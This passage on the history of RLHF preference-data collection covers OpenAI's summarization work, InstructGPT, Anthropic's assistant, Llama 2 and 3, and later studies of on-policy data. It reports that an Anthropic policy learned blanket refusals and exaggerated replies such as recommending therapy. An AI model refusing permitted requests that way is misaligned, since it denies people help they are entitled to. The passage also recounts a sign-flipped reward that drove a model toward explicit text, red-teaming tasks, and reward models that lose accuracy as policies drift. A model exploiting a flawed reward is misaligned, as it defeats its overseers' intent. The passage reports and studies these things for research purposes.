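Even the researchers disagreed with each other about four times in ten, so the difficulty of the task caused much of the disagreement. One summary may be incomplete and another clumsy, and people weigh those faults differently. On Reddit summaries, though, labelers agreed more with each other than with the researchers. This would be expected if many labelers were using the same shortcut, but the researcher figures are uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way.

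### Why quality control failed

Scale had a system for catching careless work. A small group of trusted labelers judged a large number of samples, and the samples on which several of them agreed became test questions. Scale mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work and removed anyone who did badly on them.

The live loop weakened this system in two ways. First, all the test questions used samples from the original GPT-2, so as the policy changed and its samples began to look different, a freelancer could in principle tell which questions were tests. Second, by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run was over, sometimes well after.

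The 1-to-10 ratings the project tried first were even harder to check. If most scores were 7 or 8, a lazy labeler could pass the filter by giving every text one of those scores. Scores also drifted during training because labelers adjusted their standards as the model changed, so a 7 near the end of a run might describe a better text than a 7 at the beginning. Choosing the best of four avoids this drift because the labeler only compares texts shown together.

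The software also caused problems because sampling, labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning all ran as one system, so a bug in any part could break the whole run. To find a bug, the researchers often had to turn off the live loop, test one part separately and then turn the loop back on.

While the model was being trained to write positive text, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained to produce the text labelers would like least. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the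 cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality had probably limited their results most, and that live collection had made it worse. They proposed collecting labels in batches:

1. Collect a large set of comparisons from the starting model.
2. Train the reward model on them.
3. Train the policy while the reward model stays fixed.
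4. Collect another set from the new policy and repeat.

Labelers could then take days instead of minutes, and a developer could remove bad work before it reached the reward model. The researchers could also fix one part of the system without running the others. However, the reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes within each round, which is the problem that live collection was meant to solve.

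They had compared continuous labeling with labeling only once, before training, but hadn't tested batches. They cited earlier dialogue research in which live and batch collection performed about equally well in simulation. Their runs with labels collected in advance weren't a fair test of careful batch labeling, because Scale had labeled those samples under the same demand for fast answers.

### Batches and closer contact with labelers

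Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, put the proposal into practice the following year. They sent out a large batch of comparisons for labeling, retrained their models on all the labels collected so far, and then repeated the process. They called this "offline" collection, whereas the 2019 project had used the term to mean that all labeling took place before training.

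The researchers also worked more directly with labelers than in the 2019 project, when they had dealt with most of them through Scale. This time they recruited from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and trained the labelers themselves. They used about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush.

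The researchers began by judging many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of examples. For some examples, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers could stay if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

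Labelers worked on a website that OpenAI had built for the project. Before they could see the original post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant, in notes the researchers called "naive interpretations." This helped them notice unclear sentences. If a summary contained "she told her sister she was leaving," a labeler who had just read the post would know which sister was leaving and might miss the ambiguity. The exercise also made it harder to choose a summary just because it contained familiar sentences from the post.

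The labeler then read the post and compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from strong confidence in one to strong confidence in the other. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred. They used the confidence ratings mainly for checking, and found that keeping even the less confident judgments in the training data was better than leaving them out.

Each comparison usually went to one labeler, but about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the shared questions to find labelers who often disagreed with the others, and showed labelers examples of disagreements to help them improve. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and researchers sometimes discussed difficult cases with them on video calls. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the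 weakest.

A longer project also gave labelers' standards more time to shift. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between summaries from the model that had only imitated examples and summaries written by Reddit users. Neither source was learning from the labels, so a change in how often labelers preferred one of them would suggest that their standards had shifted. The rate stayed about the same throughout.

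### Did labelers now agree with researchers?

Labelers and researchers chose the same summary 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The labelers had therefore become about as good as another researcher at predicting a researcher's choice.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the much lower ones from 2019, because the tasks were different. Labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would give 50%, and the calculation left out cases in which either person had no preference. It is fairer to compare labelers with researchers within each project. In 2019, labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, but in 2020 they agreed with researchers just as often. Some of that improvement came from hiring, because the researchers deliberately kept people who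 agreed with them, with the stated goal of getting summaries that were good by their own judgment.

The 77% figure also covers only one kind of comparison, in which both summaries came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation. The researchers had labeled more of these than of any other kind. Their estimate for the whole training set was 73%. (Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking a majority of three labels raised their agreement with researchers.)

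Agreement depended heavily on which summaries people compared. It reached about 85% when the best labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and fell to about 65% when the weakest labelers compared two varied samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on such pairs, unless they had discussed the comparisons first. This is a problem when training a model on its own outputs, because two answers from one well-trained policy are often close in quality, and people find those pairs hardest to judge.

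### Had the copying problem gone away?

In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used new labelers and found that simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts. They also used a filtered version of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size.

On news articles, labelers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers examined 143 judgments and mostly agreed with the labelers. In 20 of the judgments, the labeler had strongly favored the copied sentences. Of these 20, 13 had a human-written summary that left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline, and 10 had one that included information missing from the article. So the labelers of 2019 may have been partly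 right about the news summaries, and the researchers may have been too quick to blame a shortcut.

OpenAI never compared live and batch collection using the same models and labelers, so it is unclear how much batch collection improved the Reddit summaries. The 2020 models were also larger and had learned to summarize by imitation before reinforcement learning began. Ziegler and colleagues had tried starting with imitation in one of their own experiments, using the old labelers and live collection. The resulting model copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% without that start, though the labelers preferred the version that copied more. A better starting model can therefore account for some of the drop in copying, and better-trained labelers for some of the rest.

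### Where the 64,832 comparisons came from

The 2020 dataset is well known as a collection of judgments on model outputs, but many of its comparisons have a human-written summary on one side. Stiennon and colleagues list how many comparisons came from each pair of sources. Their rows add up to 64,709, slightly less than the published total, and they fall into three groups:

- 28,242 comparisons, or 44%, put a Reddit user's summary against a model's.
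- 26,831, or 41%, put two summaries from the same model or policy against each other.
- 9,636, or 15%, put summaries from two different models or policies against each other.

Only 23% of the comparisons included a summary from any policy trained by reinforcement learning. This is partly because such policies didn't exist when labeling began. The researchers trained reward models in four rounds, and each round used all the comparisons available by then:

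| Round | New comparisons | Total so far | New sources of model summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | A small model trained by imitation |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | Larger models trained by imitation, and the best of 8 samples |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | The first policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the best of up to 63 samples |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | Three more such policies, newer imitation models, and the best of up to 512 samples |

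"Best of 8" means that a model trained by imitation wrote eight summaries and the current reward model picked the one it scored highest. This gives labelers a preview of the kind of text that the reward model scores highly, without any reinforcement learning.

The fourth round was important because the researchers had found that a reward model could become useless if they trained a policy against it for too long. They trained several policies against the third-round reward model, each with a different KL penalty. With a strong penalty, people liked the summaries better than before. With weaker penalties, the summaries eventually got worse, until people were less likely to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored higher.

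KL divergence, the measure behind the penalty, helps explain why. The only reinforcement-learning policy in the third round's data had a divergence of 1.8 from its starting model, which means it made its own summaries about six times as probable as the starting model did, on a geometric average. The policies in the fourth round had moved further, to 3.8, 9.4 and 19. Nearly half of that round's new comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, either the one at 9.4 or the one at 19. The project's final policies had divergences of 14 and 18, so the fourth reward model's training data included summaries from policies that had moved about as far, but none from the final policies, which had not yet been trained.

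The researchers say they had no systematic plan and picked the sources that seemed best at the time, although their choices look designed to keep the labels close to the policy. They thought a simpler and more systematic approach would probably give similar results.

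## How did collection become a repeated cycle for chat assistants?

OpenAI's summarization project could use existing Reddit posts as prompts. There was no similar source for general assistants, because before they existed, few people had a reason to ask a language model for a bedtime story, a translation or help with a complaint letter. Developers therefore had to create the prompts as well as the completions.

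Conversation added another difficulty because later prompts depend on the model's earlier replies. Suppose a labeler asks for a cheap dinner idea, and the model offers a lentil soup and a chickpea curry. The labeler picks the soup and asks whether it will freeze, and that question becomes part of the prompt for the next comparison. Nobody could have written that question before the model suggested the soup, so the model has to be running while the labeler works. With two replies at each of four turns, a conversation can go 16 ways, and the labeler follows one of them.

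Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described four projects that dealt with these problems in different ways. The models are now several generations old, but the projects show how labeling and retraining came to alternate.

### InstructGPT and the supply of prompts

OpenAI's customers could send text to GPT-3, the model that InstructGPT was fine-tuned from, but they didn't often send it plain instructions. So Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write the first prompts. The labelers made up tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

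OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations for these prompts and released a trial version in early 2021. Customers tried it on a web page called the Playground, where they typed the kind of instructions the researchers needed. OpenAI notified them that it could use their prompts for training. The researchers didn't use prompts from customers' finished products, because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. They also removed near-duplicates, filtered out personal details and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

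Releasing a rough model shifted the main source of prompts from labelers to customers. Labelers had written 89% of the training prompts for demonstrations but only 20% of the 33,207 for comparisons, and customers supplied the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something new, such as a story or an advertisement, and about 8% were chats.

A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine completions for each prompt. A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before subtracting any ties.

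Those pairs hold less information than the same number of separate judgments. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the choice between A and C follows. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass through the data, because each completion in a ranking of nine could appear in eight separate training updates.

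The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the reward model ran only once on each completion. They averaged the loss over the pairs, so a ranking of nine completions didn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers had agreed with each other in the summarization project. OpenAI had chosen its labelers partly for their agreement with researchers, with 75% as a soft cutoff, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). That paper treats InstructGPT as a case of "extension", in which labelers extend the designers' own judgment to more examples than the designers could label on their own. The screening probably wasn't what made labelers agree with each other, because a second group, hired without the screening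 test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers could keep collecting comparisons from the best current policy and retraining, but they did little of this themselves. Most of their comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. InstructGPT's main feedback loop supplied prompts. Users sent requests to an early model, and the team used those requests to train later ones.

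### Anthropic's workers talked to the model

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had the same people write the prompts and judge the replies. A worker typed a message, such as a question or a request for help with a document, and saw two replies, which could come from one model or from two. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation had about four comparisons, so 44,000 comparisons represent roughly 11,000 conversations.

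The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful. They selected workers by their writing rather than their choices, because writing was easier to check and they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They vetted workers on Upwork in a similar way.

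When Anthropic's researchers later labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, so the sample may have been unusually hard. Even so, the agreement rate was much lower than OpenAI's. Anthropic had accepted the risk of lower agreement, hoping that varied data from less closely checked workers would be as good a use of money as a smaller, carefully filtered dataset.

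Workers also did a second task, red-teaming, in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. The data came in three tranches:

| Tranche | What the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-16 | The same kind of model, with a reward model choosing among several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
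| Online | A series of policies trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, and running them live affected the work. For example, workers reported slower conversations in the best-of-16 tranche, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

Even these conversations didn't supply enough prompts for reinforcement learning, so the researchers showed a language model about ten good human messages at a time and had it write more in the same style. This produced 369,000 prompts, in addition to the 137,000 from the first two tranches. The policy learned from both kinds with about the same efficiency, so a model could write prompts while people still judged the replies.

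### What went wrong when workers chose the worse reply

In the red-teaming task, workers picked the *more* harmful of the two replies. The researchers could still train on these choices by treating the other reply as the better one. They designed the task this way so that workers could get the model to behave as harmfully as possible, which was useful for other research on harmful behavior.

But the conversation continued from the chosen reply, so it tended to get worse with every turn. The comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid but few of a good assistant handling a harmful request, especially after the first turn. Bai and colleagues had wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

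The policy learned to give simple replies such as "I can't answer that", which were probably enough for a very good harmlessness score and are much easier to learn than being helpful. During training, harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparisons, while helpfulness scores still had room to improve. Many policies from this stage gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

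The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply even when trying to provoke a bad one. This would require clearer instructions, because workers in early trials sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

### Did weekly retraining help?

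Bai and colleagues began retraining weekly because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where the data contained the fewest comparisons. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward those scores. The researchers had workers compare outputs from their best policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process. They called this "iterated online" training, although each round trained a new model instead of continuing to train the last one.

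Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's replies less varied, which could have narrowed the data. To limit this, the researchers deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and points in training. Workers' choices between them also showed which versions were doing better.

The replies did improve, with the final reward model scoring the best-of-16 tranche higher than the base tranche, and the online tranche higher still. As the replies got better, workers' choices became harder to predict. The model matched their choices on 74% of held-back comparisons from the base tranche, 70% from the best-of-16 tranche and 67% from the online tranche.

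Workers clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained on the first two tranches alone. This wasn't a fair test, because the online policies were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment using only helpfulness data. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same number, with about 15,000 from each tranche. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings.

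Workers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixture. The extra quantity of data therefore can't explain the benefit, and neither can the settings.

This is good evidence for collecting new comparisons as models improve, but it doesn't show how much the weekly retraining contributed. The best-of-16 tranche, which required no reinforcement learning, made up a third of the mixture. The researchers also thought their workers had probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may simply have had better labels. They compared only one pair of training runs, although Ziegler and colleagues had found that results could vary a lot between runs.

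### Llama 2 and a million comparisons

Meta used a similar cycle on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding workers and they became faster with practice. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

Meta first paid people to write demonstrations. It stopped at 27,540 after researchers examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones. They then put more of the effort into comparisons.

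A worker wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and said how strong the preference was. Meta asked for a single choice instead of a ranking mainly to get more varied prompts. To make the two replies differ, the researchers took them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

Meta started with no comparisons of its own, so it trained its first reward models on public datasets, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI's summarization project. It replaced those models with better ones as it collected its own comparisons.

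#### Why Meta kept relabeling

The researchers collected new comparisons because the model's replies changed as it improved, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a kind of text it hasn't seen. *Llama 2* cites earlier research on this risk. The researchers therefore gathered comparisons from the latest versions of the model before each new round of tuning.

The project produced five versions trained on human feedback, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the latest model generated several replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the model to imitate it. After V4, Meta added reinforcement learning with PPO.

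The researchers trained V3 only on samples from V2, then the newest model, and found that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. In later rounds, they added the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though they give no figures. A developer may therefore need to keep old samples so that the policy doesn't lose earlier abilities, while also collecting new comparisons to keep the reward model accurate.

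#### Better models made the choices harder

Meta paid for more comparisons each week, but as Llama 2 improved, workers marked their preference as negligible or unsure in a growing share of them. Those labels are less useful. On held-back comparisons, Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted the workers' choice 80.7% of the time when they called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when the preference was negligible.

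One response was to make the prompts harder. Meta told workers to start with fairly simple requests and move on to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. The researchers tested the effect by scoring model replies to prompts from each batch. Scores fell in later batches, which suggests the prompts became harder.

Meta also used the next round of labeling to test whether the new model was better than the previous one. It included replies from both models, so the workers' ordinary choices provided the comparison without extra labeling.

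Meta collected safety comparisons separately and avoided Anthropic's problem with red-teaming. Workers still wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe replies, but they chose the reply they preferred. Meta left out any comparison where the worker chose an unsafe reply over a safe one. Even so, both replies were unsafe in 35% of the safety data.

Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, but they may have favored the model they had helped to train. The lead was smaller when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. When people judged helpfulness, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about equal. The five versions differed in how many labels they used, how new the labels were, how hard the prompts were and, at the end, the training method,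 so we can't tell from their progress how much relabeling mattered.

### Llama 3 added edited answers

Meta kept the basic procedure for its next model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, in each of which the company collected new comparisons and new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Workers again talked with the models and compared two replies at each turn. The two replies always came from different models, which could have different strengths. For example, Meta built a specialized coding model and used it to collect labels for programming questions.

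Workers rated their preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained only on the first two levels and discarded the rest. OpenAI, however, had found in its summarization project that keeping the less confident judgments worked better. The difference may be that Meta had more labels to spare.

Llama 3's workers could also improve the reply they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. This helped when both replies were mediocre, since an ordinary comparison only shows which one is less bad. The edited reply ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so a single task could yield three pairs instead of one.

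The biggest change in training was the move from PPO to DPO, which learns directly from the pairs. Meta found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially on tests of following instructions. The change also affected which comparisons Meta used:

- The reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, after the filtering.
- DPO used mainly the most recent batches, whose replies came from the best models of the previous rounds and so resembled what the current policy would write.

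The reward model still selected replies for supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt that workers had written, the latest model usually produced between 10 and 30 replies, and the reward model picked the best one. A worker's prompt could therefore help train the next model twice, once through the comparison and again through a new reply that no person had judged.

General English made up 82% of the comparisons, and the rest covered coding, other languages, reasoning and tool use. The average reply was 284 tokens, compared with 234 for Llama 2, which the researchers took as a sign that the tasks had become more complex. They raised the difficulty of the prompts after each round, concentrating on areas where the model was weak. The published statistics are percentages and averages without a total, so the size of the effort can't be compared with Llama 2's.

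### One full cycle

Anthropic's and Meta's procedures differ in detail, but a typical round combines these steps:

1. The developer puts its latest models behind a chat page, often with several versions running at once.
2. A labeler writes an opening message. In later rounds, the developer asks for harder requests or for topics on which the model is still weak.
3. The software samples two replies, from one model or two, and the labeler chooses between them. The labeler may also record how strong the preference is or edit the better reply.
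4. The conversation continues from the chosen reply. Each turn becomes a separate comparison, with everything said so far as its prompt.
5. The developer closes the batch, sets some comparisons aside for testing and removes those that are too close to be useful.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the new comparisons together with the old ones.
7. The developer trains a new policy, using the reward model, the comparisons themselves or both.
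8. The new policy goes behind the chat page, sometimes next to the old one so that labelers' choices show whether it has improved, and the next round begins.

OpenAI had moved to batches in 2020 so it could check labels before using them. Chat brought back some of the difficulty of live collection, because a model had to answer each labeler within moments. But the model stayed fixed during the conversation, so the developer could still check the labels before training on them.

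The four projects compare as follows:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year published | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Who wrote the prompts for comparisons | Mostly customers, some labelers | Labelers | Labelers | Labelers |
| What the labeler judged | 4 to 9 completions, ranked | 2 replies per turn | 2 replies per turn | 2 replies per turn, sometimes with an edit |
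| Source of the replies | Mostly models trained by imitation | One model or two | Two variants of the model | Two different models |
| Amount of data | 33,207 ranked prompts for training | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons | No total published |
| Repetition | Little | Roughly weekly, for the last five weeks or so | 14 weekly batches and five RLHF versions | Six rounds |

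### What developers have disclosed since

Descriptions of RLHF now typically include repeated data collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data, reward models, test prompts and safety policies. Two technical reports from 2025 describe how human comparisons fit into this process, which in both cases also relies heavily on automatic judgments.

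*Command A* (2025) describes a model that the Canadian company Cohere built for businesses. A model wrote most of the prompts for general instructions, so labelers no longer had to invent them. For each prompt, Cohere sampled two completions at different temperatures. Labelers rated each one separately and rewrote the better one if it did not get the top rating. The process then continued for several turns. The rewrites became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and any two versions with different ratings became a preference pair. For tasks in which the model uses software tools, Cohere took a majority vote of at least three labelers.

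Cohere also experimented with a cycle that needed no new human judgments. Researchers generated completions with the most recent models, scored them with a reward model, used the scores to build preference pairs and fine-tuning examples, retrained the models, and repeated the process. They kept human-written completions for prompts that the models couldn't answer well. Human labels still entered the cycle through the reward model. If the models drifted toward text that the reward model scored incorrectly, this cycle alone wouldn't reveal the error, which is why earlier projects had gone back to labelers after each round.

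The Chinese developer Zhipu AI combined three kinds of feedback for *GLM-4.5* (2025). Fixed rules checked what a program could check, other models graded replies against written criteria, and a reward model trained on human comparisons estimated people's preferences. Labelers considered several qualities together, including safety, factual accuracy and whether the reply followed instructions. The broadest part of this training used about 5,000 prompts across 139 narrow categories. *GLM-4.5* doesn't report how many comparisons people made, how many people made them or how often the developer collected a new set. *Llama 2* gives figures for each batch, which provide much more information about the number of comparisons and the frequency of collection, but not about the number of people.

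Some recent data collection has also moved away from the cycle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset from Nvidia, with replies from 17 models that were popular when labeling began in August 2024. The two replies to each prompt came from different models. When a conversation needed earlier assistant replies, the researchers had models generate them, so labelers didn't have to chat with a live model. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely. Anyone can train on the dataset, but its replies come from those 17 models, regardless of which model a developer wants to improve.

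## Do the compared outputs have to come from the model being trained?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all collected new labels as their models changed. Lambert attributes this to an important assumption in preference data collection, that the best comparisons come from a recent version of the model in training. He adds that this need "is not well documented". If the assumption is wrong, developers could save a lot of effort by reusing old labels or downloading other people's.

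### How comparisons go out of date

A reward model's scores are most reliable for text like the outputs compared in its training data, but training can push the policy toward text that the old model rarely wrote.

Suppose one style of answer, a short summary followed by numbered steps, makes up 0.5% of the old model's answers. The reward model scores it well, and after training it makes up 60% of the new model's answers. If a developer samples two independent answers to each prompt, 10,000 comparisons break down like this:

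| Answers in the style | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 3,600 |
| One | 99.5 | 4,800 |
| Neither | 9,900.25 | 1,600 |

(The top row is 10,000 × 0.005² for the old model and 10,000 × 0.6² for the new one.)

Only about 100 of the old comparisons include numbered steps, and nearly all of those compare them with a different style. A developer can learn from these that labelers tend to like numbered steps, but not directly which of two sets of numbered steps is better. Both responses use numbered steps in 36% of the new model's pairs, while a developer would need 40,000 old comparisons to expect one such pair.

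Changes of this size are common in RLHF. Going from 0.5% to 60% takes a KL divergence of about 2.5 if nothing else about the answers changes, which is far less than the final policies in OpenAI's summarization project reached.

The old data is somewhat more useful than the top row suggests. A reward model starts out as a language model, and what it learns about accuracy in paragraphs may carry over to numbered steps. The 99.5 mixed comparisons also help indirectly, since good steps should beat a plain paragraph more often than bad steps do. But if the reward model scores the style too high, reinforcement learning makes the policy write more of it.

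Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of accuracy in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a preference model, which picks the better of two answers, on a fixed set of comparisons and then trained a policy against it. As the policy's answers became less like those in the comparisons, the preference model picked the better answer less often.

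### DPO and texts the model rarely writes

DPO has no reward model to go out of date, but it has a related problem. Its loss measures the chosen answer only relative to the rejected one, so the loss can improve while the model becomes less likely to write the better answer. For example, if training halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of what it was, the ratio between them improves fivefold. The loss would be the same if training made the chosen answer five times as probable and left the rejected one unchanged.

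If both answers are typical of the model being trained, changing their probabilities changes what it writes. If another model wrote them, the model being trained may have given both a tiny probability from the start. Training can then widen the ratio between their probabilities even though the model would almost never produce either answer. Any benefit has to come through features that those answers share with the model's own.

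Tang and colleagues found that the chosen answers in their datasets became less probable in every experiment, and the drop was largest when the policy trained only on the fixed pairs. Those policies still improved, so a falling probability doesn't mean training has failed.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied where the lost probability goes. In a simplified problem with few prompts, training made the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. With many prompts, both became less probable, and the lost probability went to answers outside the dataset, which could be good or bad. They also saw both patterns in real language models. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, both answers became less probable. The chosen answers became more probable in a model with 7 billion parameters,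 which was trained on pairs that differed more (for example, an answer from GPT-4 against one from GPT-3.5).

### New completions without new labels

Tang and colleagues also tested how much it helps to sample new completions during training. They used four sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and votes from Chatbot Arena. A model with 11 billion parameters, trained on those comparisons, stood in for people and relabeled every pair. The researchers then trained policies with 770 million parameters in two ways:

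- In the offline version, the policy learned directly from the relabeled pairs.
- In the online version, a small preference model learned from the same pairs. The policy then wrote two new answers to each prompt, the preference model picked one, and the policy learned from that choice.

Both versions used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. The online version had no extra information about which outputs the stand-in for people preferred, since its preference model had learned from the same labels.

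The online policies still did better. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, they generally won more often when the 11-billion-parameter model judged the results, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and the Arena votes. The researchers tried many more settings for the offline version, which makes the result more convincing. The gap shrank only slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

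In one test to find the cause, they saved every pair the online policy had generated, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was trained on the same texts as the online one but did little better than the ordinary offline version, except on the Arena data. Mild shuffling, which kept most pairs near their original place, did not hurt performance. So the completions apparently need to be recent, but they don't have to come from the policy at the exact current training step.

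In another test, the researchers trained the starting model offline on pairs of answers written by the finished online policy. The answers were much better than the starting model could write, but training on them improved it only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model.

These results support sampling new completions during training, which PPO does anyway. They are weaker evidence that people need to label the new completions, because nobody labeled any here. The preference model's declining accuracy is better evidence that new labels are needed.

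Tajwar and colleagues asked when fresh completions matter most. They gave the policy simple goals for answer length, so that a formula could measure success exactly. One goal was to write answers as short as possible, which the starting model rarely did, and the other was to write answers of about average length, which it did often. They trained with PPO and varied how many answers the policy wrote before each refresh. With larger batches, more of the training used text from an out-of-date policy.

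Fresher text clearly helped with the first goal and made little difference to the second. It helped even more when the researchers also made the preference data unlike the starting model's answers. They found the same benefit in a test with general instructions, using labels from a reward model built to imitate human preferences. The numbered steps in the worked example are like the first goal, because a rare kind of answer has to become common.

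### Reward models built from a different model

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of mismatch. They tested reward models on a new benchmark, then used 17 of them to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1. Some of the reward models started from a Tulu model, and others from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model.

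The table leaves out three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score when picking the best of 16 answers | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on Tulu's comparisons, sometimes with others added (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
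| Built from Tulu, trained only on a different collection (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best on the benchmark and at choosing among answers from the unchanged starting policy, but they were the worst of these three groups for training. One of them barely improved the policy, with a final score of 54.5, about the same as the 54.2 from a model trained on reversed labels. Since these reward models could judge the starting policy's answers well, the problem probably began as the policy changed. Malik and colleagues repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

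Lambert, a co-author of *RewardBench 2*, cites it as evidence that on-policy preference data is important. The experiment doesn't quite test that, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same Tulu comparisons as several of the Tulu-based ones, and the policy still reached only 56.4. The main difference was which model the researchers started from when training the reward model, not where the compared answers came from.

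One possible reason is that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were initialized from. Malik and colleagues found this bias when they scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts, but they don't show that the bias caused the gap in training.

The first row of the table is encouraging for developers who want to borrow data. Tulu's comparisons include answers from a wide range of models, and GPT-4o chose between them. Reward models trained on this data worked well if they started from a model in the policy's own branch of the family. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

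### Where other models' answers do as well or better

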